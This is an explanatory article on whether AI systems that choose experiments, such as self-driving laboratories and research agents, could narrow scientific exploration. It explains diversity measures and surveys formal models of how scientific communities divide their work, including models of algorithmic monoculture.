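# Could AI-chosen experiments narrow the range of scientific exploration?

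## What does it mean for an AI to choose experiments, and how is diversity measured?

An AI system chooses an experiment when software, not a researcher, decides what to test next. According to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026), Jan Żytkow and colleagues published work in 1990 on the first AI system to directly control laboratory equipment. King identifies Adam, a robot from the 2000s, as the first machine to make new discoveries by choosing and running its own experiments. Adam formed hypotheses about yeast genes and picked experiments that would distinguish between them. Its successor, Eve, screened compounds for new drugs and used each set of results to choose which compounds to test next. Laboratories that follow Eve's design are now called self-driving laboratories, where software chooses each experiment, robots carry it out, and the result informs the next choice.

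Language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to write text, have since taken on some of the same work. Many laboratories use the same few models, and many share the same planning methods. If similar systems give similar advice, research could converge on the same questions and neglect unusual ones. Whether this happens depends partly on how much the software is allowed to decide and partly on how diversity is defined.

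### Three ways an AI system steers research

An AI has the least freedom when it acts as a planning algorithm, choosing from a space of possible experiments that people have defined. In *A Physical Testbed for Self-Driving Laboratories* (Qin, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a robot mixed red, yellow and blue dye with water to match a target colour. Every possible experiment was a set of four volumes totalling 250 microlitres. An instrument measured how much light each mixture absorbed at three wavelengths, and the software used the reading to choose the next mixture, 48 times in a row. One of the two planners tested used Bayesian optimization, which chooses experiments with a statistical model that predicts each result and estimates how uncertain the prediction is. The other was a language model, Claude Opus 5, which could write and run its own code. Both planners had the same space of experiments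 to choose from, and neither could add a fifth liquid.

A language model that proposes hypotheses has no list of settings to pick from. Google DeepMind (2026) describes its Co-Scientist as a group of AI agents that generate, debate and revise hypotheses about a scientific problem. Nature Asia reports that Co-Scientist proposed drug candidates and combinations for acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, and that these showed some promise in cell lines. Researchers supply the problem, and the system has no fully automated way to run the experiments.

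An AI research agent, a language model with tools and memory that carries out several steps of research, can also run the whole cycle. OpenAI connected its GPT-5 model to a robotic laboratory at Ginkgo Bioworks, and over six rounds the system tested more than 36,000 reaction mixtures for making proteins outside living cells. According to *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, the combined system designed, ran and analyzed the experiments and came up with the new hypotheses. Buntz (2026), in *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark*, cautions against crediting the AI alone for the cost savings that followed.

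Other authors classify these systems differently. King separates assistants, agentic software, self-driving laboratories and full "AI Scientists", which revise hypotheses as well as optimize. Jedlička (2026), in *Quo Vadis?*, sorts systems by their role in research and treats assistants and agents as points on a continuum. For the question of narrowing, the important difference is how much people decide before the software starts. At level 3 of King's 0-to-5 autonomy scale, a system selects and runs experiments, but people still specify the objective and the available actions. King writes that even today's more capable systems mostly work with instruments, materials and goals that people chose. A narrow set of experiments may therefore result from the limits people set rather than from the algorithm.

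### Exploration and exploitation

Laboratories have to choose which experiments to run because they can't test everything. *Agentic AI for Self-Driving Laboratories in Soft Matter* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reproduces an estimate for a chemical procedure built from successive injections. Testing every possible version would take hours with one injection and up to about 10⁴⁷ years with 32.

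Whoever chooses the experiments, whether a person or a program, has to divide a small budget between exploration, which means trying options whose value is uncertain, and exploitation, which means using the option that looks best so far. Suppose that after twenty dye mixtures the closest match is slightly too yellow. Repeating that mixture with a few microlitres less yellow is exploitation, because it builds on the best result so far. Trying a mixture unlike any of the twenty is exploration. It will probably be a worse match, but it may reveal a region that the earlier trials missed.

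The terms "exploration" and "exploitation" are widely used largely because of March's *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (1991). March argued that an organization that only explores puts resources into experiments without developing what it finds, while one that only exploits can get stuck with a stable but inferior way of working. Exploitation brings returns that are sooner, more certain and closer to the person who made the choice, so anyone who learns from experience tends to drift towards it. March added that individuals, organizations and wider social systems each need their own balance, and that what suits one may not suit another.

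### Where a search can be narrow

A search can be narrow within a single run, when one laboratory or AI agent keeps trying variations on one idea. Different runs or laboratories can also be too similar to one another, and a whole field can leave most of its subject unexplored. A small example shows why evidence about one of these problems isn't evidence about the others, though people often treat it that way.

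A hypothetical field has 1,000 candidate catalysts, in 100 chemical families of ten. Ten laboratories can each run ten tests. The table gives three ways they might allocate their tests.

| Arrangement | Families per lab | Overlap between labs | Candidates tested by the field | Families reached by the field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every lab tests the same ten candidates, each from a different family | 10 | complete | 10 | 10 |
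| Each lab tests all ten members of one family, and no two labs share a family | 1 | none | 100 | 10 |
| Each lab tests one candidate from each of ten families, and no two labs share a family | 10 | none | 100 | 100 |

In the top row, each laboratory searches as widely as its budget allows, but all ten search the same places and so miss nine-tenths of the families. Together they measure each candidate ten times, which helps somewhat if the measurements are noisy. Each laboratory in the middle row searches about as narrowly as it can, yet together they reach just as many families and test ten times as many catalysts. An auditor who visited only one laboratory could not tell the top row from the bottom one.

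Ecologists had the same problem measuring the diversity of species. In R. H. Whittaker's scheme, the diversity of a landscape equals the average diversity of its sites multiplied by the degree to which the sites differ. Counted in families, the rows of the table give 10 × 1 = 10, 1 × 10 = 10 and 10 × 10 = 100. The product doesn't account for the size of the field. Ten families would cover most of a field of twelve, but they cover only a tenth of this one, which has a hundred.

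### Measuring variety

Any measure of diversity can be used at each of these levels by applying it to the successive choices of one run, one choice from each laboratory, or everything a field has tried. Measures also differ in which aspects of diversity they capture. Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, use an older division of diversity into variety (how many categories there are), balance (how evenly items are spread among them) and disparity (how different the categories are from one another).

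**Coverage** is the share of a list of topics that a set of ideas touches. Engineers also use it when they want an algorithm to find many different solutions. *Soft Quality-Diversity Optimization* (2025), for example, divides the possibilities into cells and reports the fraction that contain a solution. *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (Tang and Yang, 2026) applies coverage to research proposals. It takes the most frequent tenth of the keywords in a field's human-written papers from the following year and counts how many appear in the AI's ideas.

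Coverage ignores balance, since a topic with one idea counts as much as a topic with a thousand. It also depends heavily on which topics are listed. Tang and Yang's list contains only keywords that became popular with human researchers, so an idea on any other subject adds nothing to the score. A low score could therefore come from a narrow search or from a wide search of subjects outside the list.

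**Shannon entropy** takes balance into account. If pᵢ is the share of choices that fall in category i, the entropy in bits is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

If eight laboratories choose among four methods and two settle on each, every method has a share of 1/4 and contributes 1/4 × 2 = 0.5 bits, so the entropy is 2 bits. If seven laboratories use one method and the eighth uses another, the popular method contributes 7/8 × 0.193, or about 0.169, and the other contributes 1/8 × 3 = 0.375, so the entropy is about 0.54 bits. If all eight use the same method, the entropy is zero. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives the effective number of methods, which is 4 in the even case and about 1.5 in the lopsided one. Coverage would count two methods out of four in the lopsided case, which overstates its diversity.

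Entropy does not measure disparity, which is how much the experiments differ from one another. It is 2 bits whether eight laboratories are spread evenly over four doses of one drug or over four unrelated treatments.

**Embedding distance** is a way to measure disparity without drawing up categories. A model turns each text into a list of numbers, its embedding, which can be pictured as an arrow in a space of several hundred dimensions. Texts with similar meanings should point in similar directions. The usual cosine distance is one minus the cosine of the angle between two arrows, so it is 0 if they point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles. Tang and Yang measure the breadth of a research area by the average distance between all pairs of ideas in it. They measure how far an idea has moved by its distance from the average position of the five papers that the AI started from. The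 two measures can differ, since a group of near-identical ideas may lie far from its starting point.

The average distance between pairs doesn't show how many distinct ideas are being pursued. If ten laboratories form two groups of five, with a distance of 0 within each group and 1 between the groups, then 25 of the 45 pairs are between groups and the average is 0.56. Ten laboratories that all differ from one another by 0.56 have the same average, although they pursue ten distinct ideas instead of two.

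Su and colleagues found that this weakness matters in practice. They built collections of texts in which only variety, only balance or only disparity increased, and checked whether 21 measures ranked the collections correctly. Average pairwise distance, the most common choice, did well on artificial data but lost about half its accuracy on sentences from Wikipedia, and its performance changed with the embedding model. They advise against using it. They tested single sentences rather than research proposals, so the result doesn't overturn studies that rely on the average, but such studies are more trustworthy when a second measure agrees. Tang and Yang also used a second measure, based on each idea's distance from the centre of its area.

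**The Vendi score**, which Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, proposed, combines entropy with similarity. One first chooses a function that rates the similarity of any two items from 0 to 1, and enters the ratings for all n items in an n-by-n table, K. Dividing the table by n and taking its eigenvalues λᵢ (numbers that summarize how much independent variation the table contains) gives a set of values that add up to one, just as shares do. The score is the exponential of their entropy:

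VS = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

The result is an effective number of distinct items. It is 1 if all n items are identical and n if no two have anything in common. With similarity set at one minus distance, the two camps of laboratories score 2, and the ten laboratories that all differ by 0.56 score 6. The score also corrects the entropy example by accounting for similarity between methods. Eight laboratories spread evenly over four unrelated methods score 4, but if every pair of methods has a similarity of 0.8, the score falls to about 1.8.

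In a chemistry example from Friedman and Dieng, average dissimilarity ranked the molecules from one simple generator among the most varied of those compared. The Vendi score ranked them the least varied because the generator had produced clusters of identical or nearly identical molecules. However, the score's reliability depends on its similarity function, and an oversensitive function makes every collection look diverse. In tests by Su and colleagues, the Vendi score performed better than average pairwise distance, but no measure reliably tracked all three of variety, balance and disparity on real text.

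### Different is not the same as valuable

None of these metrics measures the quality of an idea. Friedman and Dieng point out that random noise can have a high Vendi score, so they recommend reporting a measure of quality alongside it. A laboratory that picked reagents at random would also score well on coverage and entropy. In *Quality-Weighted Vendi Scores and Their Application to Diverse Experimental Design*, Nguyen and Dieng (2024) multiply the Vendi score by the items' average quality. Ten proposals with a Vendi score of 8 and an average quality of 0.25 would then score 2, while ten with a Vendi score of 4 and an average quality of 0.75 would score 3. The average does not show whether the good proposals are the unusual ones. This method also requires a quality rating for every item, but researchers usually have to run the experiment to find out how good an idea is.

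For *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the literature of four research areas up to the end of 2025, collected more than 90,000 proposals, and compared them with papers that people in those areas published in 2026. They scored agreement with the human papers separately from variety among the proposals. Because an idea that matches no human paper might be an opportunity everyone overlooked, they also asked experts to rate a selection of ideas without knowing which came from an AI. The proposals with no human counterpart got the lowest ratings. That counts against treating every departure from human habits as a potential discovery, but the experts were judging how likely an idea was to succeed, and a sound idea can get a low rating because it looks odd on paper.

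## Why might science do better when labs try different things?

A field can gain from variety even when everyone agrees which idea is the most promising. Suppose that four directions for solving a problem are viable with independent chances of 0.30, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10, and that one laboratory's work is enough to find out whether a direction succeeds. If four laboratories all take the first direction, they succeed or fail together, and the field's chance of a solution is 0.30. If each takes a different direction, the field fails only when all four directions fail, so its chance of success is

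1 − 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.85 × 0.9 ≈ 0.57

Spreading the four laboratories across different directions nearly doubles the chance of a solution, even though three of them now work on something less promising. A laboratory that cared only about its own chance of finding a solution would still choose the first direction.

Now suppose that a direction can succeed only if three laboratories work on it. Spreading out gives no chance of success, because no direction gets enough work, while concentrating on the first direction gives a chance of 0.30. If two laboratories were enough, the best plan would put two on the first direction and two on the second, with a chance of 1 − 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.44. The gain from variety also depends on the directions being independent. If the three weaker directions could work only when the first one did, trying all four would give the same 0.30 chance as trying the first alone.

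### Backing the theory that looks worse

The philosopher Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, asked whether a community of scientists who each reason well could still be badly run. In 1774 nearly every chemist in Europe accepted the theory that burning materials release a substance called phlogiston. Thirty years later the theory had been abandoned. Kitcher imagines that an experiment by Antoine Lavoisier in 1787 lowered the theory's probability from 0.51 to 0.49. If every chemist had followed the evidence exactly, the whole profession would have changed sides at once over a tiny difference. Someone directing the research would have wanted chemists on both sides until the matter was clearer.

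Kitcher also gives two real examples. Joseph Priestley was still defending phlogiston in the 1790s, probably for longer than was reasonable. In the 1920s and 1930s, the geologist Alexander du Toit kept working on continental drift even though geophysicists seemed to have shown that no force could move continents. Only du Toit's side eventually won. Kitcher thinks both men served their communities, since those communities could not have known in advance which stubborn minority would turn out to be right.

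To find out how a community should divide its effort, Kitcher imagines N chemists who want the structure of an important molecule. They can use X-ray crystallography or build physical models by guesswork, and crystallography has the better prospects. If n people use a method, its chance of success is

p(n) = p(1 − e^(−kn))

where p is the chance with unlimited staff and k is how quickly the method responds to extra workers. Kitcher assumes, for simplicity, that the two methods can't both succeed. The community then does best when the number of crystallographers is

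n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k

where p₁ belongs to crystallography and p₂ to model-building. Take ten chemists, k = 0.3, p₁ = 0.5 and p₂ = 0.3. The formula gives 5.9, so six should use crystallography and four should build models. Their combined chance of success is 0.63, against 0.48 if all ten use crystallography. The seventh or eighth crystallographer adds little, while the first few model-builders add a lot. Dividing the work pays when the community is large, the methods respond quickly to effort, or their prospects are close.

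But a chemist who simply picks the better method will never build models. Kitcher's answer is that ambition can lead some chemists to choose the other method. Suppose the discoverer wins a prize, and everyone using the successful method is equally likely to be the discoverer. Each chemist's chance of winning is then p(n)/n, which falls as a method gets crowded. With all ten on crystallography, each has a chance of about 0.048, and the first to switch to model-building would have 0.078. Chemists keep moving until seven use crystallography and three build models, when nobody gains by switching. The community's chance of success is then 0.62, almost the highest possible, even though none of the chemists was trying to help the community.

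Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, uses similar reasoning to explain why science rewards the first person to make a discovery and not the others working towards it, however close they were. Strevens treats this rule as a way to divide effort among research programs so that society benefits most. Scientists who want credit have to consider both how likely a program is to succeed and how many rivals are already in it, so a program becomes less attractive as more scientists join it.

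These incentives can fail when an idea needs a critical mass of workers. In Kitcher's second version of the model, returns rise slowly at first, then quickly once enough people have joined, and then level off. If even one method would need the whole workforce to reach its full potential, everyone should work on the better one, as in the case of three laboratories per direction. If there are enough people for both methods, the community should divide, but prize-seekers may all stay on one method because one person switching alone can't contribute enough to make the other worthwhile. Kitcher suggests that laboratory directors who can move a whole group at once would solve this.

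Rewarding scientists for being first also affects how much they check results. Romero (2017), in *Novelty versus Replicability*, argues that Kitcher's and Strevens's defence of the priority rule relies on strong assumptions about how well findings replicate, and that the rule systematically discourages replication. Kitcher's chemists can recognize a correct answer as soon as they have it, but when results are less certain, a second laboratory's work on the same question isn't necessarily wasted.

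### How shared results can end a search too early

In Kitcher's model, some scientists must work on a method they consider inferior. Zollman (2007) showed in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* that a community can also stay varied when everyone pursues the option they believe is best, as long as they don't all have the same information.

Zollman used a model from economics built on a bandit problem, in which a gambler faces several slot machines with unknown payout rates and can learn about a machine only by playing it. The gambler has to balance exploration, trying machines to learn more about them, against exploitation, playing the machine that seems best so far. Self-driving laboratories handle the same trade-off with an acquisition function, a formula that scores candidate experiments.

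In Zollman's introductory example, four medical researchers are deciding between an old treatment, whose success rate they know, and a new one that might be better or worse. Each researcher works on the treatment they think is better. The new treatment is better, but the two researchers who test it happen to get discouraging results.

| Researcher | Initial probability that the new treatment is better | Treatment pursued | Probability after hearing both results |
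|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.33 | old | 0.18 |
| B | 0.49 | old | 0.30 |
| C | 0.51 | new | 0.32 |
| D | 0.66 | new | 0.46 |

A result this discouraging has a probability of 0.4 if the new treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse. By Bayes' rule, each such result multiplies the odds that the new treatment is better by 0.4/0.6, or two-thirds, so two multiply them by four-ninths. D's odds fall from 1.94 to 0.86, a probability of 0.46. All four researchers now prefer the old treatment, and because they learn nothing about the new treatment by testing the old one, they never discover their mistake. If the new treatment is better, the chance of two such results in a row is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. If D had not heard about C's result, D's probability would have been about 0.56, and D would have run another experiment that might have corrected the error.

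Zollman then simulated larger groups with random initial beliefs. In a "cycle", each scientist sees the results of two neighbours. In a "complete" network, everyone sees everyone's results. A "wheel" is a cycle in which one scientist also exchanges results with all the others. A run ended when everyone had abandoned the better treatment or everyone was more than 99.99% sure of it. In 10,000 runs for each group size, scientists in the cycle settled on the better treatment most often and those in the complete network least often, with the wheel in between. The more reliable a network was, the slower it was. Zollman also tested every possible network of three to six scientists, and the more densely connected ones were generally less reliable.

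Dense networks make more mistakes because a run of unlucky results reaches everyone at once. After disappointing results, about four times as many people changed their approach in a complete network of six as in the most reliable network of that size. When only one person was still testing the better treatment, the complete network was almost three times as likely to have nobody testing it in the next round. Sparse networks slow the spread of good results as well as bad ones, so they take longer to settle on a treatment. A network can settle on the wrong treatment only when the new one is better. If the old one is better, every network eventually settles on it, because anyone who keeps testing the new one keeps producing evidence against it.

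Sparse networks succeed through transient diversity, meaning the community keeps trying different approaches long enough to test them before it settles on one. In more recent simulations, the agents consult an AI as well as one another.

Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor reran Zollman's simulations with many more settings for *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017) and found that the advantage of sparse networks usually disappears. Zollman had given the two options success rates of 0.5 and 0.501, with 1,000 trials per scientist in each round. The better option yields one extra success per round on average, but chance typically moves the count by about 16 in either direction, so misleading rounds are almost as common as accurate ones. With ten scientists, the cycle's lead over the complete network shrank to less than 2% when the better option had a success rate of 0.51, and to zero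 at 0.525 and above.

Larger communities also gained less from sparse communication. With 100 scientists and Zollman's original success rates, the complete network reached the truth in 99.12% of runs and took 20 rounds on average, while the cycle always reached it but took 1,977. Collecting less data per round increased the cycle's advantage.

In a related model by Kummerfeld and Zollman, scientists sometimes try the option that looks worse. When they did so 5% of the time, the cycle, in which each scientist sees only two neighbors' results, did better. At 35%, the complete network, in which everyone sees all the results, did better. Scientists who explore on their own initiative don't need limits on what they see of each other's results to maintain variety.

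The case for limiting communication therefore applies mainly to hard questions, where a few teams use small samples to compare nearly equal options. Rosenstock and colleagues say that nobody knows which real communities meet those conditions, but they cite an experiment in which less connected groups of people seemed to do better on more difficult searches. They also found that one of Zollman's conclusions, that good science needs transient diversity, held in all the models they discussed.

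They recommend other ways to maintain diversity. Scientists can keep investigating an option after early disappointments, or demand more data before accepting or rejecting a theory, while still sharing all their results. But in a 2010 extension of the model, Zollman found that scientists who are both stubborn and poorly informed about each other's results may never agree. Wu and O'Connor also warn in *How should we promote transient diversity in science?* (2023) that ways of creating diversity can do harm by delaying consensus on a successful theory.

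### Different projects or different strategies?

Bandit models usually give scientists two options. *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (Weisberg and Muldoon, 2009) instead models a research topic as a landscape of 10,201 squares. Each square represents an approach, a combination of questions, instruments, methods and background theories. The square's height represents the importance of what that approach would reveal. The landscape is a flat plain with two hills. Simulated scientists start on the plain and learn about the terrain by moving through it.

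Weisberg and Muldoon compared three kinds of scientist. "Controls" try to climb while ignoring others' work, "followers" prefer squares that someone has already explored, and "mavericks" avoid those squares. Mavericks did far better than the others. A group of 400 mavericks explored 90% of the valuable squares within 200 steps, while 400 followers explored only 17% in 1,000 steps. Adding ten mavericks to the 400 followers raised their share to 28%. Weisberg and Muldoon concluded that mavericks also stimulate followers, and that if being a maverick takes more resources, the best community has many followers and a few mavericks.

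In *Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015) found errors in the code for two of the strategies. A follower alone on flat ground would step back onto its own trail and then move between the same two squares forever. Controls on flat ground stood still 98% of the time. After the errors were fixed, groups of ten performed quite differently.

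| Type of scientist | Found both peaks, Weisberg and Muldoon | Found both peaks, Alexander and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Controls | 95% of runs, 6,075 steps on average | 100%, 107 steps |
| Followers | 0% | 79%, 123 steps |
| Mavericks | 99%, 80 steps | 75%, 121 steps |

The errors don't explain why mavericks did worse the second time, so the two sets of simulations probably differed in some other way. But fixing the errors removed the supposed effect of mavericks on followers. On their own, 100 followers explored 23% of the valuable squares, compared with 21% when 50 mavericks were present. The whole improvement in the mixed groups came from the mavericks' own exploration.

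Alexander and colleagues distinguish between scientists working on different projects and scientists using different strategies to choose projects, and their criticism applies to the supposed benefit of different strategies. They also simulated a population in which everyone followed the same rule of turning away from anyone nearby. With 100 members, it found both peaks in a median of 37 steps, compared with 54 for mavericks. The comparison slightly favours the uniform population, because its members had a small chance of sensing the way to a peak. Still, it shows that identical rules can produce varied research if the rules take account of what others are doing. Laboratories that share a planning algorithm needn't all run the same experiments, but an algorithm that has only one laboratory's data can't choose experiments to differ from those of the others.

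Whether copying helps also depends on the shape of the landscape. Alexander and colleagues replaced the hills with a problem of 96 yes-or-no choices, where the value of each choice depended on 16 others. When those values were random, agents who copied each other's improvements ended with the same average score as agents who worked alone, 0.66 out of 1. When similar combinations had similar values, copying reduced the average number of steps from 989 to 215. Researchers rarely know in advance which kind of problem they have.

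Thoma (2014), in *The Epistemic Division of Labor Revisited*, also criticized Weisberg and Muldoon's assumptions, but built a landscape model in which dividing the work does help. It helps only if scientists are flexible enough about changing topics and know enough about work unlike their own, and it helps more as their flexibility and knowledge increase. Scientists can use information about colleagues to adopt the same conclusions, which reduces variety, or to avoid duplicating a project, which increases it. Thoma's result therefore need not contradict Zollman's, although the two look like opposites.

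### A test on published findings

Simulations can show that a mechanism is possible, but not how often it affects real research. In *Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results*, Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans (2019) looked for evidence in biomedicine. They took published claims about how drugs and other chemicals affect genes from the curated Comparative Toxicogenomics Database. One claim was that the pollutant benzo(a)pyrene reduces the activity of the gene SLC22A3. They then checked the claims against data from outside the original laboratories, using LINCS L1000, a program of high-throughput experiments.

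Danchev and colleagues sampled 51,292 claims from 3,363 articles, with 60,159 findings in support and 4,253 against. At least 38,000 of the claims must rest on a single finding, so they can't show whether working independently leads several groups to agree. For claims with more than one finding, they could compare centralized communities, where the same authors contribute to many papers and use similar methods, with more independent teams. Claims from the centralized communities were less replicable.

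Using independent methods could make it less likely that several labs are all wrong. If three teams use unrelated methods and each has a 20% chance of being wrong, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.2³, or 0.8%. If they share a method whose flaws make all three wrong together, that chance stays at 20%, though the published record shows three agreeing papers in both cases.

The study is observational, so centralized communities may also differ in other ways, such as the difficulty of their subjects. It doesn't isolate the effect of communication that Zollman modelled, because sharing authors and methods is different from hearing about another team's results. Replication also doesn't show whether a field missed better questions, and is an imperfect guide to truth. In the simulated communities of *Scientific discovery in a model-centric framework* (2019), the rate of reproducibility had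 no causal effect on which theory the community favoured in the long run.

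## What happens in models when every lab asks the same AI?

Laboratories that all take advice from one AI system can come to share methods and mistakes, even if they have never been in contact. When many decision-makers rely on the same system and become alike in this way, the result is called a monoculture. The term comes from farming, where planting a single crop is efficient but leaves the whole field open to one disease.

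*Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (Messeri and Crockett, 2024) describes two kinds of scientific monoculture. In a monoculture of knowing, one way of asking questions and judging answers crowds out the others. In a monoculture of knowers, one social standpoint, with its values and assumptions, crowds out the others. Formal models have mostly covered monocultures of knowing, because they represent methods and choices rather than the people behind them.

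A monoculture of knowing can arise without anyone intending it. Cheap, fast or prestigious methods spread, and so do the questions that suit them. When online studies became popular in social science, for example, researchers used questionnaires more than measurements of behaviour, because questionnaires are easy to put online. Similarly, AI tools could favour questions with numerical answers. A team that builds such a tool also makes dozens or even hundreds of judgements about data and training, which later users rarely see. Messeri and Crockett think the risk of a monoculture remains even when everyone uses the tools competently, because AI-based research would still spread by being more productive.

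Messeri and Crockett warn of an "illusion of exploratory breadth", in which scientists believe they are exploring every testable hypothesis but are exploring only those that AI tools can test. Suppose a field has 1,000 testable hypotheses and its AI tools can test 200 of them. Researchers who had tested 190 and counted only those 200 would think they had covered 95% of the field, when they had covered 19%.

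Messeri and Crockett argue that AI could narrow the range of scientific exploration, but they don't estimate how much reliance on the same AI is too much. Formal models can't settle that for real science either, but researchers can use them to work out what must be true for shared advice to do harm.

### Better advice, worse results

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves that sharing an AI can do harm even when the AI is working normally and is more accurate than the people it replaces. In the paper's model, two firms each hire one person from the same group of candidates. A firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or with an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each hires its highest-ranked candidate who is still available.

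A small example with research projects works the same way. Two laboratories each choose one of three projects, exactly one of which will succeed. An AI ranks the successful project first 70% of the time, second 15% and last 15%. A laboratory making its own ranking puts it first 60% of the time, second 20% and last 20%. All errors are independent, and the laboratory that chooses second can't choose the same project as the first.

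| Rankings used | Each laboratory's chance of getting the successful project | Chance that one of them gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Both use their own | 44% | 88% |
| One uses the AI, the other its own | 50.5% with the AI, 40.5% without | 91% |
| Both use the AI | 42.5% | 85% |

Each laboratory does better with the AI, whatever the other does, so both adopt it and both end up worse off than if it had never existed. This happens because when the AI's first choice is wrong, its second choice is right only half the time, while a separate ranking by the other laboratory would be right 70% of the time. A much better AI would remove the problem. If it ranked the successful project first 80% of the time and second 10% of the time, two laboratories sharing it would succeed 90% of the time, more often than with two independent rankings.

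Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that if two conditions hold, then however accurate the human evaluators are, there is a more accurate algorithm that both firms would adopt even though it leaves them worse off in total. The first condition is that when two equally accurate rankings put different candidates first, the top candidate on each is still better on average than the second candidate. The other is that the firm hiring second does better when the firm hiring first uses a less accurate ranking.

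The losses in their examples are small. With three firms and four candidates, each firm's average result was about 0.551 with the algorithm and 0.552 without it. With two firms and three candidates, the loss was about 4%. Some kinds of ranking error don't produce the problem. In a standard model called Plackett-Luce, sharing a ranking makes no difference, and in one example with 15 candidates, a firm did better by using its competitor's ranking than by using an equally accurate independent one.

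Jon Kleinberg and Raghavan left open how large the loss could be. In *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos proved that when firms choose their advice selfishly, the people they hire are together worth at least half as much as under the best possible arrangement. The proof starts with the candidates each firm would hire under the best arrangement. If at least half of their value has gone to other firms before the firm's turn comes, that value still counts toward the total because those candidates have been hired. Otherwise, more than half is still available, and firms could expect to get at least that much by switching to the advice they would use under the best arrangement. Since no firm gains by switching, the firms must already be doing at least that well.

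The guarantee holds for any number of firms and sources of advice, provided that each source is more likely to rank two candidates correctly than incorrectly. The loss can come arbitrarily close to half, and it can grow without limit if there is no limit on how biased the advice can be.

Duplication is a bigger problem in research than in hiring, because two laboratories can work on the same project without knowing it, while two firms can't hire the same person. If neither laboratory in the example knew the other's choice, both would choose the AI's top-ranked project, and the chance that at least one succeeded would be 70%. With independent rankings, it would be 1 − 0.4² = 84%. The AI would have to be right 84% of the time to match that.

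### A simulated research community

The firms in these models make one decision each, but scientists revise their methods many times, learn from one another and can reject advice that doesn't work. *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin, 2026) simulates a community of 100 agents that do all of this.

Each agent stands for a research team. In the running example, the teams are developing drugs for a neglected disease, and each team's strategy consists of 20 yes-or-no decisions. Ten are computational, such as how to predict a molecule's properties, and the AI can advise on them. The other ten, such as how to involve patients' communities in a trial, are outside its reach. The quality of a strategy d, called its fitness, is

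f(d) = (1/N) Σ φᵢ(dᵢ; S(dᵢ))

where N is the number of decisions, here 20, and S(dᵢ) is the set of K other decisions that affect the value of decision i. The term φᵢ is what decision i contributes, a number from 0 to 1 for each combination of settings. The simulation generates a new set of contributions for every run and rescales them so that the best possible strategy scores 1.

This set-up is called an NK landscape, after its two parameters. Alexander and colleagues used a similar set-up, with 96 yes-or-no choices, to study copying. If K is 0, a team can settle each decision separately and combine the answers. In the main simulations K is 9, so changing one decision also alters the value of about nine others. A simplified case with two decisions and invented scores shows the difficulty.

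| | Prediction model trained on cell data | Prediction model trained on animal data |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments in cells | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Experiments in animals | 0.3 | 0.8 |

A team in the bottom right corner scores 0.8 and can't improve by changing only one decision, although changing both would raise its score to 0.9. It is stuck on what modellers call a local optimum, a strategy better than all its neighbours but not the best overall.

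In each round, a team makes one of three moves. With a probability of 0.1, it copies the whole strategy of the most successful team it has contact with. Otherwise it either asks the AI or explores on its own by changing one randomly chosen decision within its expertise, which covers ten of the 20 decisions in the main runs. A team accepts a change only if its score rises, but the attempt uses up the round either way. If teams ask the AI in a quarter of the rounds when they aren't copying, they spend on average 10% of all rounds copying, 22.5% asking and 67.5% exploring.

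The first AI that Fazelpour and colleagues tested gives every team the same advice. It finds the highest-scoring team in the community and passes on that team's ten computational decisions. It ignores the other ten decisions, both the top team's and those of the team asking for advice.

### When uniform advice helps

Fazelpour and colleagues compared each community with an otherwise identical one without AI, and ran every setting 1,000 times. They measured transient diversity by counting the decisions on which each pair of teams differed, averaging over all pairs, and summing over the rounds. Nearly every community ended with all its teams using the same strategy, with or without AI, so the AI could change only how long the teams stayed different and how good their final strategy was.

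Uniform advice cut transient diversity by 25% on average. Its effect on the final strategy depended on how far the problem splits into separate parts, which Fazelpour and colleagues measure by its modularity:

ρ = Σ k_in / (Σ k_in + Σ k_out)

For each decision, k_in is the number of decisions of its own type (computational or not) that affect its value, including the decision itself, and k_out is the number of the other type that do. When K is 9, k_in and k_out add up to ten. At a modularity of 1, all ten are of the decision's own type, at 0.8 about eight are, and at 0.6 about six.

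When modularity was 0.8 or more, communities that used the AI at low to moderate rates ended with better strategies than communities without it. At 0.7 or less, the AI's advice made hardly any difference at best, and it did harm when teams asked for it often. Yet diversity fell further at high modularity, where the advice helped, than at low modularity. A fall in diversity therefore doesn't by itself show that a community is doing worse, since its teams may be converging on a good strategy.

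One of the two ways harm arises is when teams usually accept the advice, so they all copy the computational decisions of the best performer so far. The community improves quickly and then settles on a local optimum, much as Zollman's fully connected scientists could settle on the wrong treatment because they all saw the same early results. This is why the benefit of uniform advice shrank as teams used it more, even when the problem split cleanly in two.

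Where teams usually reject the advice, they lose the time they spend asking for it. Suppose the leading team in the example works with cells and a cell-trained model. The AI will recommend that model to a team that works with animals, whose score would fall from 0.8 to 0.3 if it adopted the model. The team rejects the advice, but it has lost a round in which it could have tried something of its own. When many teams lose rounds this way, they make fewer discoveries, and other teams have fewer good strategies to copy.

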